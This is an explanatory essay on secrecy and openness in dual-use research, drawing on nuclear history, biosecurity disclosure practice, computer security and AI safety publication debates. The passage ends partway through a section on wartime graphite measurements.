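# Secrecy and Openness in Dual-Use Research: Nuclear Weapons, Pandemic Preparedness and AI Safety

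## What is dual-use knowledge, and what does keeping it closed involve?

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that people can use for protection or another good purpose, but also to cause serious harm. The usual example is the genome of a new virus. Laboratories that have the sequence can design a vaccine before they receive a sample of the virus, as vaccine makers did after researchers released the coronavirus genome in January 2020. Someone who wants to make or alter the virus can start from the same sequence. A design for a nuclear bomb has no comparable protective use. A state may feel safer for owning bombs, but knowing how a warhead works does not make a city any safer from one. Most disputes about secrecy in research concern knowledge that lies somewhere between these two examples.

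The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the term more narrowly. Its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies it to knowledge, methods and products that come from "peaceful and legitimate research" and that someone could turn to harmful purposes. "Dual-use research of concern" is the subset that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. WHO wrote these definitions for the life sciences but adds that the principles hold for other fields. Limiting the term to peaceful research leaves out most of what the wartime bomb programmes learned, some of which was later used in power stations. The wider sense includes knowledge of any origin, so it is more useful for comparing fields.

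Weapons-grade knowledge is knowledge that removes a main obstacle to building or using a weapon of mass harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggest that high-risk information should add a significant capacity for harm to what is already widely available. They also suggest that when a weapon depends on several pieces of information, the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to disclose. That piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, rather than an experimental result. A single finding can be both weapons-grade and protective.

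In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this danger a general name. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term does not cover harm from false information. Three of the types he lists come up often in arguments over secrecy.

Bostrom defines a *data hazard* as a risk from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. His typology sorts information by how it can cause harm and, as he acknowledges, leaves out its benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide what anyone should publish.

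An *idea hazard* is an idea that can be dangerous even without details. For example, the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. A demonstration that the bomb works is also informative, even if the demonstrator explains nothing.

An *attention hazard* arises when somebody points to a potent idea or piece of data that is already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, and a pointer shortens that search. Lewis and colleagues give the example of Japan, which began developing biological weapons after Western powers publicly renounced them in the Geneva Protocol, because it took the renunciation as evidence that those powers thought the weapons useful. Bostrom also notes that the better defenders are at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more an enemy can learn from their conclusions.

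### What can be closed

Suppose a laboratory finds that a certain change lets a virus escape a vaccine. Its staff could withhold four things: the fact that such a change is possible, the specific change, the method they used to make it, and the altered virus itself. The same distinctions apply in other fields. For example, anyone with a seismometer can learn from a nuclear test that such a weapon is possible, while the design stays secret and the fissile material stays under guard.

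The last layer, the object itself, has traditionally been the easiest to control, because inspectors can count containers and customs officers can stop a crate. Files are harder to control, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how different fields handle sensitive findings. In 2013 someone illicitly shared information online about a handgun called the Liberator. Even where the law forbids such sharing, people can copy a file many times before anyone takes it down.

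The difference matters for artificial intelligence because the dangerous object is a file. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. A thief can copy them without removing the originals, so the owner may not notice. In biology too, Lewis and colleagues argue that information is increasingly the main security concern, more than material. One reason is that a laboratory able to synthesise an organism from a published genome doesn't need a sample.

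### The degrees of closure

Researchers usually have options between full publication and secrecy. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for choosing among them at the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at the research organisation RAND. Researchers score the likelihood of harm and its consequences, each from 1 to 5. The two scores point to one of four outcomes: publish as usual, publish without the methods or sensitive data, share the results only with people who need them, or do not do the research. For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences is published without its methods. The scores are rough. Atanda and colleagues warn that the same pair of scores can cover likelihoods as far apart as 0.01% and 1%, so they want managers to use judgement as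 well, especially for unlikely catastrophes.

Other fields have added further degrees of closure. The most complete is not doing the research at all, which is the only one that leaves nothing to steal. This can be a temporary pause. In 1974 biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The Asilomar conference that followed concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

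A group can also do the work without publishing it. Companies routinely do this for commercial reasons. Wasil and colleagues describe one AI company that classifies its information as secret (for named individuals), private (for a broader defined group) or public, and tells staff only what is relevant to their work.

Redacting means publishing with the dangerous parts removed. *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether AI models reveal hazardous biomedical information, is a careful example. Its public version includes the scoring rules, the analysis code and descriptions of all 24 scenarios, but replaces the sensitive entities, quantities and procedures with placeholders. Other researchers can therefore check how the test works without learning what the withheld answers contain. Redaction can serve more than one purpose. When OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in 2023, it withheld the model's size,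 hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

Delaying a release gives developers time to see what happens. OpenAI released its earlier GPT-2 model in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version, so that it could update its view of the risks before releasing the larger ones. The case for waiting is that a group can later release something it has held back, but nobody can take back what is already out, an asymmetry that Wasil and colleagues stress.

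In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a weakness first tells those who can fix it, and tells the public later, so that there is time for a fix. This is an established practice in computer security, where a software maker can often write a fix and send it to users before attackers learn of the flaw. It works only if someone can fix the weakness and the finder knows whom to tell.

Under managed access, only vetted users get the result, dataset or model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risky biological tasks, includes two paired example evaluations and keeps the full set of 107 under restricted access. AI companies do something similar when they let customers send questions to a model without releasing its weights. The weak point is that vetted users may not keep the material restricted. One expert consulted by Atanda and colleagues said it is very hard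 to control information further once a government has it, even on a need-to-know basis.

Unlike the other ways of keeping knowledge closed, state classification is backed by law. Since 1985, American policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Lewis and colleagues explain that when a finding is too dangerous for that, the government relies on classification or export control. Officials normally have to decide that a document is secret. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secret from the moment anyone produced it.

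Outside classified work, whoever holds the result chooses among these steps. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) notes that there is still no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of such research. Many journal editors check manuscripts for dual-use dangers, but voluntarily and unevenly.

### How a secret ends

A leak is any escape of a secret from the group meant to hold it, whether through theft, spying, an insider or carelessness. Bostrom describes a country that invents a weapon, loses the blueprints to enemy spies, and later faces its own invention in war. He also conjectures that secrets may leak faster the further ahead a country gets. If so, a leading country that races on gains little and only speeds up everyone's progress towards worse weapons. He offers no data for this, but anyone planning to rely on a lead would have to consider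 the possibility.

Rediscovery happens when outsiders find the same result independently, so guards and encryption do not prevent it. How soon it happens depends on who is looking. Lewis and colleagues reason that if the likely adversaries are few and highly skilled, an easy discovery is safe to share, because they probably have it already or soon will. But if they are numerous and unskilled, many of them might never make even an easy discovery on their own, and publishing it would give it to them.

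Secrets can also get out through inference, without theft or independent discovery. Outsiders work out from silence or hints that a secret exists, and sometimes what it is. According to Bostrom, an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. Late attempts at secrecy are especially prone to this, since a public dispute over whether to release a paper draws attention to the paper. It is harder to say how often suppression backfires. The incubator Nonlinear, in a summary of writing on information hazards, relays the observation that most discussions repeat the same ten or so stories, while successful suppressions by their nature go uncounted.

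### What AI safety research is, and why some of it is dual-use

AI safety research is work on making AI systems safe or measuring how dangerous they are. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) mapped the technical part of the field in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They describe its aim as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and divide it into three areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking the outcome. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong.

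Much of this is harmless to share. Song and colleagues compare it with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but collaborate on safety information. But a method that makes a model follow instructions can also make it more useful to whoever gives them. One such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list it as a technique with "capability externalities", meaning that making the model safer also improves its performance.

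Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further in *Misalignment or misuse?*, arguing that methods that make AI predictable and obedient remove an obstacle to misuse, because a system that did not do what its operators wanted would be of little use to a criminal or a dictator. They cite the developers of Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a written set of principles, who acknowledged that their work makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". What someone can make a model do depends largely on their access to it. Any user can try to talk a model out of its restrictions, but retraining it requires permission to adjust the model, and some techniques require access to its internal workings. Someone who steals the weights has effectively the same access as the designer and can do all of these things.

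Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung state the limits of the argument. They are chiefly concerned with future AI that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work, they examine only a few techniques, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They also see no comparably direct route to misuse from research on robustness, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under attack. *Position* (2026) warns of the deliberate misuse of alignment methods (methods for making AI follow intended goals and values), but rejects a halt to the research, arguing that poorly aligned models already harm people and make crime easier.

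Measuring dangerous skills poses a different problem, because a test has to describe the skills it measures. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents perform biological tasks that bear on security, and found that models already match or exceed experts on some of them. Governments and developers need to know this, but *ABC-Bench* acknowledges that publishing such a test creates an attention hazard. It leaves out one prompt, on evading screening, and covers only abilities that the open literature already documents. It judges that the benefit to safety testing outweighs the remaining risk. Bucknall and colleagues add that questions in tests that touch on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can involve sensitive national-security information, which a research partner might then take elsewhere.

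### Open defence, secured weapons

One common answer to these problems is that people can develop defences in the open, but weapons-grade knowledge must be secured. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar position. It presents 542 prompts for checking whether AI models refuse the right biological requests. Its stated purpose is to help restrict access to "the tiny fraction of information" that could lead to catastrophe while keeping the rest of biology accessible.

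The answer assumes that someone can tell protective knowledge from knowledge that enables weapons, preferably before publication. Lewis and colleagues deny that biology has any "bright lines" for doing so. The answer also assumes that the secured part will stay secret long enough to matter, despite spies, rival discoverers and outsiders who can draw conclusions from what goes unpublished. The first assumption looks easier to meet for nuclear weapons, because nobody needs a bomb design to defend against a bomb, than for pandemic preparedness, where a vaccine designer and an attacker may want the same genome.

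## When does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

When attackers and defenders can use the same result, the case for publishing it depends partly on who would gain more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a way to assess this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They took the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where scholars use it for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe use it for whether publishing a result helps attackers or defenders more.

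The dispute over GPT-2 prompted Shevlane and Dafoe's paper. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, and its critics also drew on that field. One student who had helped replicate GPT-2 told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, so a delay of several months seemed excessive. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons about software flaws would hold for language models, and wanted a way to compare fields.

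Their framework mainly covers deliberate misuse. It leaves out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a result that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

### What attackers gain

Publishing makes little difference to attackers who would get the knowledge anyway, whether by rediscovering it, learning it from other attackers, or waiting for another research group to publish it. Researchers often defend publishing by arguing that somebody else soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard this argument and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. If every group publishes because it expects the others to, the result is published even when all of them would have preferred to withhold it.

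Attackers have to absorb a publication before they can use it. Whether they do depends on their expertise, how much the publication explains and where it appears. They also need whatever it doesn't supply. Some publications contain everything necessary for an attack, but often an attacker would still have to invest heavily and acquire other knowledge. Defensive research can help attackers too. For example, a description of how a detector works may show them how to avoid it.

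Publication helps attackers most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it themselves. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, even very capable attackers learn something from it. If the publication includes a working attack program, novices can use it too. In an AI publication, the scientific idea therefore matters most to skilled teams, the code to less skilled ones, and the model weights to anyone who cannot afford to train a model.

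### What defenders gain

A publication can give defenders an idea for a defence or warn them of a danger. Its value to them depends on whether they would have known anyway. A warning is valuable when it identifies one of a system's many hidden weaknesses, but it adds little when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology. Defenders must also be able to apply what they learn, and they benefit more if publication brings more people into the search for a solution.

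A weakness may have no solution. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change would remove the weakness or whether it is fundamental to the system. They also ask whether defenders can detect an attack, whether detection is enough to stop or deter it, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. Even a good solution has to reach the people at risk at a price they will pay. A website's owner can protect every visitor with one change to the code, whereas a better lock protects only the buildings whose owners install it.

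The table applies these questions to three cases. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss all three, but not factor by factor, so some entries are inferences from what they wrote.

| Question | Software flaw | Pathogen that vaccines handle poorly | Technique for faking images or text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often: flaws are fairly easy to find | Some states might; most groups would not | Some states might; few others would have the original idea |
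| Can they absorb it? | Yes, if it comes with attack code | Only with training in biology | Yes, if it comes with code or a trained model |
| What else do they need? | Often just a computer | A laboratory, materials and practical skill | Computing power, unless the model is public |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | Often not: many flaws stay hidden | Depends on the result | Large online platforms might |
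| Can defenders use it? | Yes, and publicity presses the maker to act | Specialist laboratories can, slowly | Yes, to build detectors |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually, and it removes the flaw | Perhaps not | In part: detectors miss some fakes |
| What does the fix cost, and how fast does it spread? | Little; updates spread automatically | A lot; it has to reach people one by one | A lot, if people must change what they trust |
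| Whom does publishing favour? | Usually defenders, if the maker hears first | Often attackers | Varies; attackers more often than with software |

Software flaws and viruses differ most clearly in how well defenders can fix them. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and the repair removes it completely. For some viruses, decades of work have not produced a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV. Publishing more about how to make such a virus gives defenders knowledge they may be unable to use.

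### Why the software habit does not carry over

In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research* (2012), the security specialist Bruce Schneier recounts the long dispute that produced computer security's current rules for disclosing software flaws. At first, researchers who found a flaw privately told the software's maker. Companies often ignored these reports because nobody else knew about the flaws. Researchers then began to announce that flaws existed without giving details, but companies dismissed the flaws as theoretical and threatened to sue. So researchers published everything, sometimes including attack code, and companies learned to issue fixes quickly. Researchers now commonly give a company a month or two of warning before they publish. Schneier thinks this arrangement would collapse if researchers could no longer threaten to publish in full.

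The threat works because there is a company to pressure. *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), an essay by a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, points out that biology has no such company. A specific fix for a biological threat can take years, a general one may not be possible, and protecting people in the meantime can be extremely expensive. The essay praises the openness of computer security but concludes that people who work on biological threats are right to be more cautious.

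Physical locks fall in between. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple and fully effective countermeasure short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing such a flaw was normal in his own field, but owners would have had to change their locks by hand in each building.

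Faked text and speech exploit social habits, which are also hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud worked because people take a familiar voice as good evidence of who is speaking, a habit that is nearly always useful. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but someone would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms. Forgers can also adapt to a detector. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, tested what happens when a detector removes the articles it recognises. The remaining articles were harder to catch unless the team trained the detector on many of them.

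In a 2020 analysis they called preliminary, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their reasoning about fixes has held up well because it depends more on how people and institutions behave than on what any particular model can do.

Even for software, whether publishing favours defenders depends on repairs keeping up with discoveries. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws, to about 50 partners so that they could secure their software before the model's wider release. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. At that rate, flaws can be found faster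 than anyone can check and repair them. *The time window* concludes that an embargo is only useful if somebody fixes problems while it lasts.

Some parts of biosecurity do have a vendor who can fix flaws, such as the tools that DNA synthesis companies use to screen for dangerous orders. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) adapts the rules of software disclosure to these tools. For example, someone who finds a weakness should not publish it without a patch, set the developer an impossible deadline, or test a tool without permission. Millett expects agreement on what the finder *should* do to be much harder to reach, and wants work on a reporting system to start now.

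### Deciding before the result exists

Late attempts at secrecy can backfire, so Lewis and colleagues recommend trying to foresee hazards before the work begins. They don't think a list of restricted topics is enough. The US policy they discuss covered seven kinds of experiment on specified organisms, and they can easily imagine dangerous work that it didn't cover.

Lewis and colleagues offer rules of thumb to supplement such lists. Information is more dangerous when it can substitute for something else an attacker lacks. It can also become more dangerous with time, so researchers should consider which techniques are about to become cheap. Lewis and colleagues want researchers to be more careful when they are unsure how dangerous something is, because underestimating a hazard can do far more harm than overestimating it. They accept that nobody could have predicted some hazards.

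Their second recommendation is to compare how much the information would help good and bad actors, starting with the worst plausible use. Research on a toxin that is hard to spread widely calls for less caution than a result that might help someone make vaccine-resistant smallpox, so smaller benefits can justify publishing the toxin research.

Finally, they recommend disclosing information in whatever way most disadvantages plausible bad actors relative to good ones. Researchers might use managed access, or publish a finding without pointing out how to misuse it. They can also leave out tacit knowledge, as most papers already do. Each of these methods has drawbacks, and may work less well as science becomes more accessible. Wide release is sometimes better, since a treatment may come sooner if more laboratories can work on it. Influenza raises a further difficulty because dangerous strains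 can also arise naturally. Details of how a flu strain might become contagious could help an attacker, but the people who monitor wild strains need those details to know what to look for.

Anyone who follows these recommendations has to say whom they are worried about, but the recommendations include no rule for settling disagreements about the size of the benefit or the harm.

### Openness as a source of strength

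The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a much more general security case for openness in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989). He took the phrase from Niels Bohr, who said that secrecy was the best weapon of a dictatorship and that openness should be the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz conceded that openness also helps a country's adversaries, but argued that the open country gains more in a long peacetime rivalry.

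Kantrowitz's main reason was that secrecy makes some mistakes harder to correct. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that science advances by trying out ideas and eliminating errors. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to preserve for prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics can attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings. Inside a secret project, the argument tends to become a political fight, which the stronger side wins whether or not it is right. Secrecy also hinders new ideas, because an inventor whose superiors are not interested cannot easily win support outside the project. Kantrowitz expected the damage to be greatest in ambitious projects, because a small improvement depends more on planning than on discovery.

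Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts organisations. An American order of 1982 forbade officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassment, and he read these prohibitions as a list of what people use secrecy for. He argued that the corruption spreads gradually, as staff see colleagues get away with such abuses and copy them. This was how he explained the successes of wartime secrecy, since a new organisation with good habits can work in secret for a few years before those habits decay.

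Kantrowitz's remedy was to run open research programmes alongside the secret ones but separate from them. His best example is cryptography. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians, partly because it might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that if other countries' secret experts could miss flaws that a few outsiders would find, America's could too. He still accepted secrecy for submarine positions and for the designs of decoys that help missiles get past defences.

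Kantrowitz's essay offers few cases as evidence. It relies heavily on the observation that technology advanced fastest in the most open societies, which differed from others in many ways besides openness. Kantrowitz knew that the historical case was incomplete, and said in a Reason profile, *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, that he would like to know the history of secrecy better.

Later critics of the essay have replied that anyone can collect favourable examples. Secrecy has had successes too. For example, the NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. These critics admit that their own examples are also selective. A list of ways secrecy can go wrong does not show how much secrecy a country should have.

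Critics and defenders of the essay came to see the central question as whether the damage from secrecy keeps growing. If it does, every secret institution eventually becomes a liability. If the damage stays roughly constant, a country can tolerate it for as long as the secrets are worth more. The NSA and the large defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without an obvious collapse in quality, though nobody can observe how well they would have done in the open. Private companies also develop most of their products in secret and still innovate. Competition may explain this, because a company that hides its mistakes for too long loses out to rivals, and a government agency has no comparable rival.

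Another reply is that people should disclose information selectively, to whoever will do more good than harm with it. That often means publishing to everyone, especially when nobody is likely to misuse the result or when the likely misusers already have it. Sometimes it means telling only the people who can build a defence. Lewis and colleagues recommend something close to this. As a reason to take the risks of openness seriously, they cite Al-Qaeda, which began its biological weapons programme after Americans expressed concern about bioterrorism.

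Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, give a theoretical reason why secrecy can sometimes help invention. In their model, a researcher has a risky idea and a manager decides whether to pursue it. An early trial would do political damage, perhaps because it might waste money or cause a scandal. In an open agency, the manager approves the trial only if the chance of a promising result, multiplied by the gain expected in that case, at least equals that damage. Many unusual ideas fail this test. In a secretive agency, the researcher can run the trial without telling the manager, and she bears most of the blame if it goes wrong. If it goes well, she brings the evidence to the manager, who can then approve the project at less risk.

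Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with two American programmes from the early Cold War. CORONA produced the first reconnaissance satellites. MKULTRA was the CIA's attempt to develop mind control, and its exposure in the 1970s led to decades of reform. The same freedom from supervision made both possible, so the model supports part of Kantrowitz's complaint as well as the case against him. The model concerns secrecy towards colleagues and superiors, and an agency could in principle reduce that while still keeping its results from foreign rivals.

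Kantrowitz compared rival states, and his argument is weaker when the adversary is a small group. An open society may invent faster than a closed one, but a terrorist who needs a single published result does not have to match its pace of invention.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Users need to protect only the key, a short piece of secret information that they can easily change.

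Many people use the same cipher, so its design is likely to leak, and replacing it means replacing equipment or software everywhere, while a stolen key is easy to replace. Publishing the design lets outsiders find its weaknesses before anyone relies on it. Schneier describes an American competition for a new hash algorithm, a basic building block of computer security, which drew 64 entries from more than a dozen countries. Experts around the world then spent years looking for flaws in them.

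Schneier warns virologists that their secrets will be fragile too. Leaving out technical details gives limited protection, because the general idea can be dangerous without them. Difficult techniques also become easier, and he expects that a doctoral student will be able to do in 20 years what is impossible today. National controls also have limits. When the NSA restricted funding for some research on ciphers, the work moved to Europe and Asia.

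Kerckhoffs's principle holds that secret designs tend to get out, and that designers should build systems that remain safe when they do. The first claim applies to viruses as much as to ciphers, but the second requires a system that somebody can design. Nobody can issue a new human immune system after an attacker learns how to evade the old one. *When Biology Becomes Software* (2019), which Schneier wrote with a biologist, also points out that there is no way to "patch" the people, animals or crops that are susceptible to a new organism.

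A vaccine is a partial exception. Henning Makholm, a reader of Schneier's 2012 essay, compared it to updating the list of threats that antivirus software recognises. It prepares the body for a particular pathogen and leaves the rest of the body unchanged. Makholm also noted that developing a vaccine may take years or decades, which is a long time to keep the original discovery secret.

Open scrutiny of a nuclear bomb design cannot make cities safer. Basic facts about blast and fallout do help civil defence, as Shevlane and Dafoe note, but people can learn them without learning how to make a bomb. The fact that secrets leak easily is a reason to keep few of them and guard them well, because a leaked bomb design cannot be made harmless by replacing it, as a leaked encryption key can.

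### Building the defences first

If defences take years to build, one response is to start on them before the threat arrives. In 2002 Nick Bostrom called this strategy differential technological development, which means slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He thought people probably could not stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors to come early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

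Whether publishing a finding helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on which defenses already exist. Publishing a discovery about a virus might help attackers today but do little harm once doctors have a drug that works against that virus's whole family.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, since a ban, like a lock, is worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people. His larger objection is that people often cannot agree which technologies are protective. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles would make war more likely, because a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Some people see geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, as protection against global warming, but Bostrom listed forms of it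 among the technologies to avoid. Even a vaccine can help an attacker, who can immunise his own side before attacking.

Opinions about which technologies reduce risk also change. In 2002 Bostrom counted surveillance and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) among the technologies that could reduce a broad range of risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now describe work on superintelligence that way. He accepts that existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, are often easy to classify. The long-run effects of new technologies are hard to predict, and he suggests that independent people with varied views should reassess them regularly.

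*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives a deeper reason for the difficulty, which is that learning to control a system in order to improve it very often means learning to make it worse. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. Experts can also miss a danger in something they have studied closely. The designers of an American thermonuclear bomb tested in 1954 expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction.

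Fire safety is Nielsen's example of a defence that works without restricting knowledge of the threat. Anyone can learn to start a fire, but societies protect themselves with building codes, safer materials, alarms and fire services. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures. Such defences depend on institutions that change slowly, and Nielsen worries that AI will speed up the discovery of new threats more than it speeds up those institutions.

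## What did nuclear secrecy achieve, and how long did it last?

A bomb design has no protective use, so the history of nuclear weapons is mainly evidence about whether a secret can last long enough to matter. Physicists began trying to keep nuclear knowledge secret in 1939, and historians can now compare what the physicists withheld with what other countries knew at the time.

### The physicists' own censorship

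The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear explosives before anyone had found a reaction that could power them. In 1933 he began to wonder whether a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, could make a nucleus give off two more neutrons, each of which would do the same to another nucleus. Such a chain reaction could release enormous energy. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks Szilard hoped the patent would interest officials and never expected it to stop the Germans (Grace 2014, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*).

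In 1935 Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

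In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research quiet. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he thought was remote, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

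A chain reaction was possible only if fission released new neutrons. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was studying this, that he might soon send a cable proposing that nobody publish. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group published its finding that fission does release neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Under pressure from Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, Fermi asked the journal to hold them.

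Szilard argued that there was still a secret to keep, because nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove later who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. British physicists promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr agreed to take part, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

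Joliot-Curie's group refused to join the pact. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away at best. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and, as a result, the money for research on nuclear power. An American press release, which wrongly described their discovery as confirming earlier work in Washington, had convinced them that the main facts were getting out anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to set aside this kind of reasoning.

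On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the accepted figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart thinks Szilard's scheme had come "within an inch of success".

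After war broke out in September, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States continued. Szilard withheld a paper on how a nuclear reactor might work. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few. The result mattered because a reactor fuelled with natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, also asked him to.

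Soon afterwards Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, which scientists later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley describing the first step of the process Turner had predicted. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists protested, including some in Britain.

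The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a better system. Through a committee of the National Research Council, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee approved harmless papers for publication and withheld sensitive ones, which it circulated to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that their authors would not lose credit. Within weeks he and his colleagues controlled what American journals printed about fission, although they had no legal power to do so and the government took no part.

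### Did the silence on graphite mislead Germany?

Weart suggested that publishing the American result on carbon might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured the neutron absorption of graphite and concluded that it was too high for a reactor. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water that also works as a moderator. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research, recounts that this made the programme dependent on supplies from Norway, which Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted. On this account, the Germans would have corrected Bothe's mistake if Fermi had published his figure.

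Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, checked the story by translating the German reports and recalculating the measurements. Physicists on both sides calculated absorption from the measured distance that neutrons travelled through graphite and a figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Both sides used a scattering figure that was about a fifth too low, so Bothe put the absorption of his graphite at 9.2 millibarns (a measure of how likely a nucleus is to capture a neutron), when the correct value was about 7.7. Even the correct value was higher than the 3.2 millibarns of pure carbon and the 4.1 of the best graphite in the first American reactor. The German graphite was worse because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

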